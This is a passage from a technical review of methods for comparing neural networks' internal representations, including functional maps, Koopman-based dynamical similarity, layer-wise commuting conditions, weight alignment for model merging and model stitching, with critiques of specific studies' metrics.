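The method's results depend on the number of eigenvectors, the descriptors, and the distance used to build the graphs. For word vectors, performance jumped at about 25 eigenvectors, where it matched the score of a functional map computed from the true pairing. For two autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, distances to ten anchors worked better as descriptors than class labels or heat diffusion. When Fumero and colleagues rotated a set of digit activations, C was diagonal, as expected. Adding noise made C less clearly diagonal, but graphs built from angles were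 less affected than graphs built from ordinary distances.

### A similarity score that misses large distortions

Fumero and colleagues also use C to score how similar two representations are. If a matching preserves distances, C is orthogonal and CᵀC is the identity matrix. Their score is

1 − ‖off(CᵀC)‖² / ‖CᵀC‖²,

where off keeps only the entries away from the diagonal.

They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and used the score to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. They report slightly higher accuracy than with CKA or canonical correlations. This check is useful, but a score can pass it without measuring distances correctly, because layers at different depths differ in many ways.

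The score is perfect whenever CᵀC is diagonal, even if CᵀC is far from the identity. For example, if C = diag(1, 0.1), then CᵀC = diag(1, 0.01). This matrix has no off-diagonal entries, so the score is 1, even though C shrinks the second function to a tenth of its size.

If the rows of Φ_X and Φ_Y correspond to the same inputs, the functional map of the true matching is C = Φ_YᵀΦ_X, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spans. When C = diag(1, 0.1), the networks share one function exactly, but their second functions are 84° apart. The score is 1 here, and it would still be 1 if the second functions were perpendicular.

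The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of eigenvectors. If the first network's two eigenvalues are equal, any rotated pair of eigenvectors is equally valid. Rotating the pair by 45° leaves the principal angles unchanged, but CᵀC now has 0.505 on the diagonal and 0.495 off it, and the score falls to 0.51. The map in the opposite direction, Cᵀ, still scores 1. Fumero and colleagues give a proof that the score is symmetric, but it replaces CᵀC with a different matrix. The mean squared cosine, ‖C‖²/k, is 0.505 in both directions, whichever eigenvectors we choose.

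Keeping more eigenvectors would not fix the score. With all n eigenvectors, C is orthogonal for every one-to-one matching, even a random one, so every pair of networks gets a perfect score.

In another experiment, Fumero and colleagues moved the activations of one CIFAR-10 class steadily away from the others. CKA kept falling, while their own score, according to Maiorca, dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78. They consider this robustness, because a linear classifier can still separate the class. But moving a class changes its distances to all the others, which should affect a measure of isometry. The plateau probably occurs because the edges between the class and the rest soon have almost no weight, after which the graph hardly changes. The score therefore seems to reflect which activations are neighbours more than how far apart they are.

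### A negative result for images and text

Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, tried functional maps on a harder pair, the image encoder DINOv2 and the sentence encoder MiniLM, using 1,000 captioned photographs. Given 500 known pairs, the functional map found the right caption for 4.3% of the photographs, compared with 55.5% for orthogonal Procrustes. Functional maps can be chained by multiplying their matrices, but going from DINOv2 through MiniLM to another text encoder gave only 0.3%, compared with 1.3% for a direct map and 0.1% for guessing.

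The gap between the methods is partly an artefact, because the known pairs were among the 1,000 used for testing. With 20, 100 and 500 known pairs, which made up 2%, 10% and 50% of the test, Procrustes scored 2.1%, 12.1% and 55.5%. Most of its successes may therefore be pairs it was fitted to. The functional map was also tested on the known pairs but still scored poorly.

Sarkar also argues that the encoders have similar complexity but different orientation. The two lists of 50 eigenvalues were nearly the same, with a typical difference of 0.043 after rescaling, but the eigenvectors did not seem to correspond. On average, the diagonal entry accounted for less than 5% of the squared norm of each row of C. The orthogonality error, ‖CᵀC − I‖/k, was 70.15, whereas well-matched shapes typically score below 0.1.

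An error of 70 is too large to be a property of the encoders. For any one-to-one matching, the singular values of C are cosines and cannot exceed 1, so with k = 50 the error is at most 1/√50, about 0.14. The fitted C was therefore far from the functional map of any matching. Sarkar estimated C from 50 known pairs in 50 dimensions, with only a light penalty on its size. The linear fit for word vectors also failed when there were as many pairs as dimensions, because the estimate is unstable in that case.

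The low diagonal share is also inconclusive. Because the 50 eigenvalues are crowded between 0.03 and 0.66, individual eigenvectors can differ even if the spans agree. Since all 1,000 pairs were known, Sarkar could have computed Φ_YᵀΦ_X directly and compared its mean squared cosine with the chance level of 50/1,000 = 0.05. The similar eigenvalues are weak evidence too, as Sarkar acknowledges they may partly reflect how both graphs were built.

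### Diffusion maps that remove each network's distortion

Latent functional maps use each network's own distances. Bertalan and colleagues instead tried to cancel the distortions each network introduces, so that only the geometry of the inputs would remain.

To do this, they pass a small neighbourhood of each input through the network and compute the covariance Σ of the resulting activations. If the network stretches some direction threefold, the variance along it is nine times as large, and dividing by the variance undoes the stretch. The corrected squared distance between activations y_i and y_j is

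d² = (y_i − y_j)ᵀ(Σ_i⁻¹ + Σ_j⁻¹)(y_i − y_j),

with a pseudoinverse where Σ has no inverse. They convert these distances into similarities, exp(−d²/2ε), adjust for uneven sampling, and use the leading eigenvectors as new coordinates. This procedure is called a diffusion map. Let φ be the diffusion map for the first network and ψ the one for the second. If the corrected geometries agree, the two sets of coordinates differ only by an orthogonal matrix O, which a few known pairs can determine. The complete transformation is

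T = ψ⁻¹∘O∘φ.

O is linear, but T usually isn't. If ordinary distances replaced the corrected ones, the two sets of coordinates would differ by an unknown smooth distortion that a few pairs could not determine.

In the most realistic experiment, two convolutional autoencoders learned to denoise images of a rotating 3D horse, with a different camera for each network. Only the angle of rotation varied, so a single coordinate described the data and O was a sign, which two known pairs determined. The transformation let the second autoencoder's decoder produce the second camera's view from an image taken by the first. In a two-dimensional test with five neurons from each network, the coordinates agreed up to a rotation, except for some discrepancies at the edges.

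These results are weak evidence about what the networks learned. The corrected distances approximate distances between inputs, so the method should succeed for any two networks that keep the inputs distinct. Sufficiently wide networks generally do this even without training. The method is better at detecting lost information. Bertalan and colleagues trained two small networks on the left half of the parabola −x² and tested them on both halves. One network's output folded back on itself, so there was no invertible map between the outputs over the whole range, although there was one between the hidden neurons.

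The method also needs matching neighbourhoods of inputs for both networks. Turning a horse by a small angle produces them naturally, but sentences have no obvious equivalent to a small rotation. Bertalan and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with inputs that vary in many independent ways.

### What must correspond beforehand

Each of these methods starts from a known correspondence, such as pairs of inputs, class labels or neighbourhoods. Maiorca's thesis centres on this idea because a correspondence between inputs narrows down which transformation could relate two networks' coordinates. The strongest kind is a set of identical inputs, followed by image–caption pairs and translated sentences, then shared labels, and finally matching statistics such as means and covariances.

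The choice of correspondence also determines what the map preserves. A map learned from photographs paired with captions aligns their content, but one learned from photographs paired with versions in the style of Van Gogh isolates the style and would be useless for finding captions. A successful map is therefore evidence that the representations agree on whatever the chosen pairs have in common, which may be much less than the whole feature space.

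Maiorca distinguishes two ways to use a correspondence. One represents each activation by its similarities to the anchors, computed separately in each network. This makes any number of networks comparable, but their own later layers cannot use the new coordinates. The other, which includes latent functional maps, fits a map from one network's activations to a second network's original coordinates. The second network's later layers can use the result, but every pair of networks needs its own map.

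The thesis gives no conditions that guarantee two networks will align, and leaves the question to experiment. Maiorca expects networks trained on unrelated domains not to align, but did not test this. Such a test would help show whether the methods can fail when they should. Maiorca adds that latent functional maps offer no reliable way to choose the number of eigenvectors in advance, and that they assume every point in one sample has a counterpart in the other. Ovsjanikov and colleagues' framework has extensions for partial shapes, but Fumero and colleagues have not yet adapted them to networks.

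## Maps that must agree with each network's layers

Functional maps and diffusion maps compare two networks at one layer each, without testing what the networks compute next. The strong form of the shared-feature-space claim requires that translating one network's features into the other's and then applying the next layer gives the same result as applying the next layer first and then translating. For systems that repeat the same step, mathematicians call this requirement conjugacy. A network applies a different function at every layer, which makes the requirement much easier to satisfy than it looks.

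### Conjugacy and Koopman operators

Suppose f moves one system forward by a step and g does the same for another. The systems are conjugate if there is an invertible map h with

h∘f = g∘h.

For example, coffee in a 20 °C room might lose a tenth of its excess temperature every minute. One minute of cooling takes a Celsius reading x to f(x) = 20 + 0.9(x − 20) and a Fahrenheit reading y to g(y) = 68 + 0.9(y − 68). These maps are conjugate through h(x) = 1.8x + 32, because converting to Fahrenheit before the minute passes gives the same reading as converting after.

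The Koopman operator K_f describes what a step does to functions of the state. It turns a function u into K_f u = u∘f, which gives the value u will have one step later. Like a functional map, K_f is linear even if f is not. The map h also defines a linear operator, Uv = v∘h, which turns functions on the second system into functions on the first. Then

K_f U v = v∘h∘f = v∘g∘h = U K_g v,

so conjugacy implies K_f U = U K_g.

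Conjugate systems therefore share eigenvalues. If K_g v = λv, then K_f(Uv) = U K_g v = λUv, so Uv is an eigenfunction of K_f with the same λ. In the coffee example, v(y) = y − 68 is multiplied by 0.9 every minute, and so is Uv = 1.8(x − 20).

In practice, researchers choose a finite list of functions and use least squares to fit a matrix that predicts the functions' next values from their current values. The simplest version, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), uses the measured coordinates themselves, often with some of their past values. The fitted eigenvalues depend on the list and can differ even between conjugate systems. For example, the maps x → x/2 and x → x/4 are conjugate through h(x) = x|x|, but if the list contains only the function x, the fitted eigenvalues are 1/2 for the first map and 1/4 for the second.

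### Why equal eigenvalues are not enough

Two linear systems whose matrices each have distinct eigenvalues are conjugate if and only if those eigenvalues match. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* states this for all linear systems, but it fails for some matrices with repeated eigenvalues. For example, the identity matrix and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) both have the eigenvalue 1 twice, but they are not conjugate. No linear change of coordinates turns the identity into the other matrix, because H⁻¹IH = I for every invertible H. No nonlinear change of coordinates does either, because the identity leaves every point in place, while the other matrix moves (0, 1) to (1, 1).

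Even a perfect match between complete Koopman operators does not establish conjugacy. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows this with two systems that shift infinite sequences of random symbols by one place, one using two symbols and the other three. The shift leaves only constant sequences unchanged, so the first system has two fixed points and the second has three. A conjugacy would have to pair these off, so none exists. Yet a length-preserving linear operator that does not come from any map between points turns one system's Koopman operator exactly into the other's.

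### Comparing fitted Koopman matrices

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares two systems through their fitted Koopman matrices F and G. The distance between the systems is the smallest value of ‖G − QFQ⁻¹‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. Godara and colleagues object that DSA searches the wrong set of matrices. They argue that different systems can look alike because many orthogonal matrices do not come from a map between states, and that conjugate systems can look different because many maps between states give non-orthogonal matrices.

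They propose searching over candidate maps h instead. For each candidate, they compute the matrix P that it induces on the chosen functions and measure how far PF is from GP. They tested this method and DSA on ten versions of the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), whose behaviour ranges from settling at a point to chaos. Distorting the coordinates of one copy should not change the pattern of distances between versions. As the distortion grew, the correlation between original and new distances fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for their method. When they described the same systems with sine waves on one side and polynomials on the other, the correlations were 0.67 for DSA and 0.98 for their method.

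These tests favoured the new method, because Godara and colleagues gave it a family of candidate maps that included the true one. The systems were also one-dimensional, and searching over maps between activation spaces with thousands of dimensions would be far harder. One of their objections matters less for networks run on the same inputs. An exact map between the two sets of activations carries one distribution onto the other, so U preserves lengths averaged over the data. An orthogonal Q is then reasonable, provided the chosen functions span matching spaces. But DSA can still accept a Q that does not match states at all, so a small distance does not show that two networks have the same features.

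*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* compares only eigenvalues. It treats a network's weights as the state and each training step as a time step. Reordering the neurons leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the researchers did not have to match neurons between networks. They trained networks with 5, 10 or 40 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, with 25 runs per width. They concluded that the 5-neuron and 40-neuron networks have non-conjugate training dynamics, but that networks of the same width can have conjugate dynamics even when their initial weights differ.

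The tests gave conflicting results on the effect of width. A test on the distances between sets of eigenvalues found significant differences. But in a test that shuffled eigenvalues between the 5-neuron and 40-neuron networks, 55% of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one. Both tests compare how weights change during training, so two runs could have the same eigenvalues and still produce networks with different features.

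Naiman and Azencot come closer to identifying features, but they analyse one network at a time. They trained a recurrent network with 256 hidden units to judge whether film reviews were positive, then fitted a matrix that predicts each hidden state from the previous one. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had a magnitude above 0.99. A signal along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.994 keeps more than half its strength after 100 words, compared with about 0.003% for an eigenvalue of 0.9. Projections onto the four corresponding eigenvectors rose at positive or negative words, and another eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad". A recurrent network applies the same function at every word, so the same map would have to relate two such networks' hidden states before and after each step. It would therefore make sense to compare the networks' eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

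Other researchers treat a network's layers as the steps. In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2026) replaced nonlinear layers of small trained networks with linear operators fitted by DMD. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.3% on a simple two-dimensional task and from 97.2% to 95.8% on handwritten digits. This shows a linear operator can imitate a layer's effect on ordinary inputs, but the work does not identify features or relate one network to another.

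*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) applies DMD to a language model's hidden states from layer to layer. It compares topics within a single model, using the subspaces of activation space spanned by each topic's leading modes. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) treats the layers of a transformer as a Koopman system with a control input and uses the spectral decomposition to define circuits.

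### A separate map for every layer

Let f_l be layer l of one network and g_l the same layer of another. If T_l translates the activations that enter the layer and T_{l+1} those that leave it, the commuting condition is

T_{l+1} f_l = g_l T_l.

The central difficulty is that T_l and T_{l+1} can be different maps. Suppose both layers are linear, with matrices A and B of the same size and rank r. Any matrix of rank r can be written as PDQ, where P and Q are invertible and D has r ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Write A = PDQ and B = P′DQ′, and choose T_l = Q′⁻¹Q and T_{l+1} = P′P⁻¹. Then

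T_{l+1}A = P′DQ = BT_l,

so the condition holds exactly, whatever the two layers have learned.

If every layer is a square invertible matrix, the same construction works for the whole network. We can choose any invertible T_0, set T_1 = B_0T_0A_0⁻¹, and continue in the same way to the last layer. A trained stack of such layers can therefore be matched to a random stack of the same width. For linear layers in general, invertible maps relate two networks exactly when their widths and the ranks of all products of consecutive layers agree. For example, suppose one network keeps only the first coordinate at two successive layers, while the other keeps only the first and then only the second. All four layers have rank 1, but the product of the two layers has rank 1 in the first network and is zero in the second, so no invertible maps relate them.

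Allowing nonlinear maps makes the condition weaker still. If f_l is invertible, T_{l+1} = g_l T_l f_l⁻¹ satisfies the condition for any g_l. If a layer is smooth but not invertible, suitable coordinate changes can still turn it locally into any other smooth layer with the same dimensions and rank, wherever the rank of the Jacobian (the matrix of the layer's derivatives) is constant.

A little more is preserved globally. Suppose a layer gives one output for both dog photographs and another for both truck photographs, while a second layer gives one output for the large dog and another for the other three photographs. Relabelling inputs and outputs can't turn one layer into the other, because the groups have different sizes. For continuous activations, the shapes of the groups can also matter, such as whether the activations with a given output form a line or a loop. But these properties are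 still far less than researchers mean by a feature. Even sparsity is not preserved, since we can always choose coordinates that turn a linear layer into D, which has at most one nonzero entry per row.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem by matching networks to algorithms instead of to other networks. They applied an invertible map to each layer's activations and assigned parts of the result to the algorithm's variables. To test the match, they replaced one of these parts with its value from a different input, mapped the activations back, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, the match was 100% accurate even for language models with random weights, on a task of choosing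 which of two people receives something, so accuracy alone can be uninformative. The map's complexity is still informative, because simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed.

The maps therefore need restrictions, and both the architecture and the data suggest some. A convolutional layer cannot mix distant parts of an image, and a transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, so a map that scrambled these positions would be hard to justify. Within one position, the first linear layer usually mixes the data's original coordinates. Nonlinearities are a better source of restrictions, because ReLU and similar functions act on each neuron separately.

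### Linear maps on both sides of a nonlinearity

With a nonlinearity between them, two linear maps can no longer be chosen freely. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that they force the individual neurons to correspond. Let z be the input to a ReLU layer, and let W and W′ be the weights that follow it in the two networks. Leaving out biases, the commuting condition is

T′W ReLU(z) = W′ReLU(Tz).

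The slope of the left side changes abruptly where a coordinate of z crosses zero, and the slope of the right side does so where a coordinate of Tz crosses zero. The two sides can be equal only if these boundaries coincide, so each coordinate of z that affects the left side must be a multiple of a single coordinate of Tz. For example, if T rotates two neurons by 45°, the slope changes along the axes on the left and along the diagonals on the right, so no choice of T′ can make the two sides equal.

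A neuron matters in this sense if its input is positive for some data and negative for others, and the next layer uses its output. Yamins and Nayebi define m as the smallest number of such neurons the architecture needs to reach a given loss on the task. In a layer of width d, at least a fraction m/d of the neurons must then match. If a task needed 300 of a layer's 512 neurons, at least 300, or about 59%, would match. Yamins and Nayebi do not estimate m for any real network.

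If two networks have no redundant neurons and their final layers are linearly related, then the neurons in all their earlier layers provably match, except in rare special cases. In the linear case, by contrast, only the ranks have to agree.

Real networks fit this theory only loosely. Wang, Hu and colleagues found almost no matching neurons in the middle of deep image classifiers, and the networks that Godfrey and colleagues compared had only moderate neuron-matching scores. These results don't contradict the theorems, because fitted maps are inexact and trained networks may have many redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of the theorem that allows small errors, but it depends on a constant they have not calculated for standard architectures. Without that constant, we can't tell how good a linear fit must be to guarantee that neurons match.

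For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that individual axes should match inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, while the residual streams need only be related by an affine map.

### One map for every layer

The residual stream has a restriction of its own. Since all the blocks share its coordinates, it is natural to use a single map T at all depths. If F_l and G_l are the two networks' blocks, the condition becomes

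T(h + F_l(h)) = Th + G_l(Th),

and subtracting Th from both sides gives TF_l = G_lT for every l.

Each block now has to satisfy the original form of conjugacy, with the same map before and after, so eigenvalues become informative again. If the blocks are linear, with matrices A_l and B_l, we need B_l = TA_lT⁻¹ for every l, with the same T each time. Suppose one network has A_1 = A_2 = diag(1, 2), and the other has B_1 = diag(1, 2) and B_2 = diag(2, 1). Separate maps at each depth could match these networks, because all four matrices are invertible. A single map could match A_1 to B_1 or A_2 to B_2, but not both, because it would then have to turn A_1A_2 = diag(1, 4) into B_1B_2 = diag(2, 2), which has different eigenvalues.

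In real transformers, normalisation restricts T further, essentially to rotations and overall scaling. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, too few to make the billions of weights in two unrelated models match by chance.

Tests of this condition should score the blocks' outputs F_l(h) rather than the running total. If a block changes the activation by only 10% of its length, predicting no change gives a squared error of just 1% of the activation's squared length. A map could therefore seem to commute with the block while getting the block's whole computation wrong.

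### Tests between separately trained transformers

No published study appears to have measured the layer-by-layer error in the commuting condition between independently trained large models. The closest evidence comes from matching weights and from measuring how activations affect the output.

McCann tested whether the weights of toy transformers with about 104,000 parameters matched after the networks were aligned using the architecture's symmetries. To pass, two networks needed a mean squared difference below 0.001 in every weight matrix. The largest difference was about 7.5 for fully independent networks and about 0.5 for networks with the same frozen input and output matrices. McCann also used one network to predict how much disabling or altering each component would affect another network. The predictions had correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 with the measured effects, well below the 0.99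 threshold. McCann attributes these failures to rotation, but the alignment was supposed to account for rotations of the residual stream. Either it didn't find the right rotation or the networks also differ in other ways. Rotations aligned activations well in McCann's other experiments, so a rotation can evidently align activations without making the layers' computations match.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the blending experiments of Theus and colleagues to much larger models. They added an overall scale factor and maps inside each attention head to the earlier reorderings and single rotation. In exact form, these transformations don't change the function a model computes, so if they made two models' weights equal, every block would satisfy the commuting condition. The table shows the loss barrier,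 which is the extra loss of the worst blend.

| Pair of models | No alignment | Aligned by weights alone | Aligned to reduce the blends' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Aligning by weights alone barely helped, and in two cases it made the blends worse. The same kind of alignment had worked much better for small GPT-2 models. The results in the last column are impressive, but its alignment was chosen to make blends predict WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the barriers were also measured on WikiText.

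Some of the improvement seems to be adaptation to that text. For Pythia-6.9B, the original models had perplexities of about 13 (lower is better), while a blend of 90% of one and 10% of the other had 9.7 and the even blend had 15.7. The barrier is 0.18 when measured from the originals, but 0.48 when measured from the 90% blend. The blends also lost much of their ability on other tasks. For Pythia-1B, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 83.9% to 64.4%.

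It is also unclear how independent the models in each pair are. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the original data and the other on a deduplicated version. The list of checkpoints does not show that their initial weights differed.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested a condition on all the computation between one layer and the output. For each word, they computed the direction v at that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, averaged over many contexts. A small change δ in the activation changes the word's score by about v·δ. Suppose T translates the first model's activations into the second's, and v′ is the second model's direction for the same word. If the word's score changes by the same amount in both models, then v·δ = v′·Tδ for every δ, so v = Tᵀv′. When T is a rotation, this gives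 v′ = Tv, so the same rotation should translate both the activations and these directions.

One study fitted rotations on 6,000 words for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, then used them to translate the directions for 300 other words from the first model to the second. Adding a translated direction changed the second model's probabilities for other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own direction for the same word. The rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and shuffling the words gave a correlation of about zero.

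In late layers, much of this could come from the models' output vocabularies, since a linear map fitted only to their unembeddings, which ignores the layers in between, scored 0.68. The layers contributed far more at 20% to 33% of the way through the models, where that map scored below 0.5 and the computed directions scored about 0.85.

These scores compare two responses of the same model, but the commuting condition requires the two models to respond alike. When Murphy and Brostow gave each model its own direction for the same word, the correlation between the two models' responses was only about 0.45. Their test could also miss differences between individual layers that cancel out before the output. Because they fitted the rotations separately at each depth, their results don't show whether a single rotation would work throughout the residual stream.

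## Stitching one network's layers onto another's

Researchers can also test a map between two networks by stitching, which means running one network up to some layer, translating its activation with the map, and letting the other network's later layers finish the computation. This tests whether the second network can use the translated activations, whereas a regression score measures only how close they are to the second network's own. What a success means depends heavily on how the map was trained.

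### Three ways to train the connecting map

Call the first network, f, the sender and the second, g, the receiver. Split each at a chosen layer into an early and a late part. The stitched network is

h(x) = g_late(T(f_early(x))),

where T is the stitching layer. Both networks stay frozen, and only T learns. T is nearly always affine, because a more flexible map could solve the task by itself. In a convolutional network T applies the same affine map at every position in the image, and in a transformer it applies the same one to every token.

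Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare three established ways to train T:

- on labels, so that h classifies the inputs correctly
- on the receiver's outputs, so that h gives the same probabilities as g
- on the receiver's activations, so that T(f_early(x)) is close to g_early(x), which is the familiar linear fit.

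To illustrate the difference with the four photographs, suppose the receiver puts trucks at a horizontal coordinate of 2 and dogs at −2, and uses the vertical coordinate for size. Suppose also that its later layers use only the horizontal coordinate, as the log-odds that the photograph shows a truck.

If we train T on activations, it has to match both coordinates. An error in size counts as much as an equal error in the horizontal coordinate, even though size doesn't affect the later layers. If we train T on outputs, it can mix up large and small, but it still has to put trucks at 2. If we train it on labels, it doesn't have to put them at 2 either. The receiver gives "truck" a probability of 0.88 at 2, for a loss of 0.13, but the loss is almost zero at 10, so training on labels pushes trucks far beyond anywhere the receiver itself would put them.

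Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore say that the first two objectives may be too forgiving and the third may be too harsh. They add a compromise that matches the receiver's activations at the stitch and at later layers, up to the last one before the classifier, so an error that the later layers discard counts for less.

### Why stitching looked like good evidence

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues used it to measure similarity, as did Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) reports that both groups could stitch networks trained on the same task under different settings with very little loss of accuracy. Some of Bansal and colleagues' pairs joined a network trained with labels to one trained without them.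 They connected these results to what they called the Anna Karenina hypothesis, that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

They also ran a control with an untrained sender. Accuracy fell as they moved the stitch deeper, which suggested that T alone did not account for the accuracy seen with a trained sender.

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues stitched late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. Early and late layers are thought to serve different functions, so either that belief is wrong or stitching can succeed between dissimilar representations.

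### Stitching in colours, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue for the second explanation. They began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained the receiver to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. They trained one sender to recognise the colour and ignore the digit, and another only on plain patches of colour. They then trained T on labels, using images in which each digit always had its own colour.

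The receiver alone was 97.8% accurate on these images. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when either colour-trained sender was stitched in before the first residual block. The usual criterion would therefore count networks that rely on colour and networks that rely on shape as fully compatible. Untrained senders also beat the receiver's own accuracy, so a high score in this test was not even evidence that the sender had learned anything. Bansal and colleagues' control evidently works only if the data contain no cue that random filters preserve.

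A colour-trained network might still carry some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a network trained on colour patches with no digits. They stitched it into a receiver trained on ordinary grey digits, and trained T to map each colour to a digit class. Accuracy was 100% at every layer. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so T had to make the later layers classify a 7 as an 8. This also worked, but less well at early layers.

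For the most extreme sender, Smith and colleagues used artificial "activations" instead of a network. They made thousands of these by picking a random vector for each class and adding a little noise. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 receivers, alongside stitches between real networks. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer indicates the class.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before the classifier | Receiver alone |
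|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 76.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Some pairs cannot be stitched together, as the first column and the last row show. But an ImageNet classifier counts as compatible with random noise under this method, so the method cannot measure whether two networks encode the same features.

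### How matching class clusters can be enough

Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds largely because both sets of activations form well-separated clusters, one per class. T then only has to map each of the sender's clusters to a region that the receiver assigns to the right class.

An affine map can send d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions anywhere in that space, such as three points in the plane. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so one affine map can send the centres of 1,000 classes anywhere. The spread within each class hardly affects this, because two of Smith and colleagues' random centres at that layer are typically about 18 units apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1 in each direction. A convolutional T has less freedom at earlier layers, where there are fewer channels and the same map must apply at every position. This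 may be why noise failed there, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped.

They tested the explanation by widening the clusters. With a digit receiver, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as the noise rose from 0.5 to 1.0. The drop is in the predicted direction but small. I find the shifted-label experiment more convincing, so the argument for the explanation does not depend on this result.

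At the last layer, the best stitching error no longer depends on the receiver. There, g_late is a matrix W_g that turns activations into class scores, and the sender's own classifier is another matrix, W_f. If the rows of W_g are linearly independent, we can choose T so that W_gT = W_f, and the stitched network then computes exactly what the sender computed. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove more generally that when the late parts are linear, the best stitching error is the sender's own best error.

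The results in the table fit this well. The ImageNet network is 76.1% accurate on its own images, and scored 74.3% when stitched to the Stylized network's classifier. The Stylized network is 56.2% accurate on its own images, and scored 49.2% when stitched to the ImageNet network's classifier. Similarly, the 88.4% for birdsong measures how well a linear classifier can separate ten ImageNet classes, and is unrelated to birdsong itself.

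### Training on activations instead

Smith and colleagues train T on labels in most of their experiments, which leaves open whether a stricter objective would do better. Balogh and Jelasity compared training on labels with training on activations, using ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For a given layer, each method should rate as most similar the layer itself within the same network, and the layer at the same depth in another network. The table shows how often each method got this right.

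| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched accuracy, T trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitched accuracy, T trained on activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Error of the activation fit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

With label training, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. T started from the activation fit, which never makes this error, so the training on labels must have caused it.

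Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the receiver normally produces. In most cases the detector could separate the label-trained stitch's activations from the receiver's own almost perfectly, even when the stitched network classified images very well. Activation training produced normal-looking activations whenever it yielded high similarity. A label-trained stitch can therefore succeed by putting the receiver into states it does not normally enter.

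The table also shows that, between two ResNets, the error of the linear fit identified the matching layer more often than the accuracy of the network stitched with that fit did. Running the later layers therefore made the comparison worse, at least for matching layers. Stitched accuracy did better in another test, where the researchers removed directions from a layer and checked whether similarity fell along with the accuracy of a linear probe. The rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.92 for activation-trained stitching and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

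Balogh and Jelasity still consider a failure of label training useful evidence that two networks differ, because the method is very forgiving. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because a failure may only mean that training did not find a good T.

### From a good fit to a good stitch

A close enough fit on activations does guarantee a good stitch. Insulla and colleagues prove this for tasks scored by squared error. Let E_g be the receiver's root-mean-square error on the task, and let E_T be the root-mean-square error of the best linear fit from the sender's activations to the receiver's. Let κ be the largest factor by which g_late can stretch the distance between two activations. Their bound is equivalent to

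E_stitched ≤ E_g + κE_T.

The translated activation differs from the receiver's own by E_T, and the later layers multiply that difference by at most κ. Stitching therefore adds at most κE_T to the receiver's existing error, E_g. If E_g = 0.3, E_T = 0.1 and κ = 2, the stitched network's error is at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Insulla and colleagues present this as a bound by kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. The quantity in the bound is the variance that the sender's span misses, summed over the receiver's principal directions. It differs from CKA, which also weights directions by the sender's variance.

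The bound may be too loose to use for deep networks, because the layers' stretching factors multiply. If each of five layers can stretch distances threefold, κ can reach 243, and the bound in the example becomes 24.6. The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Insulla and colleagues note that two representations can be similar in the stitching sense without being aligned. The clustered noise is an extreme case of this.

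### Inputs the sender cannot tell apart

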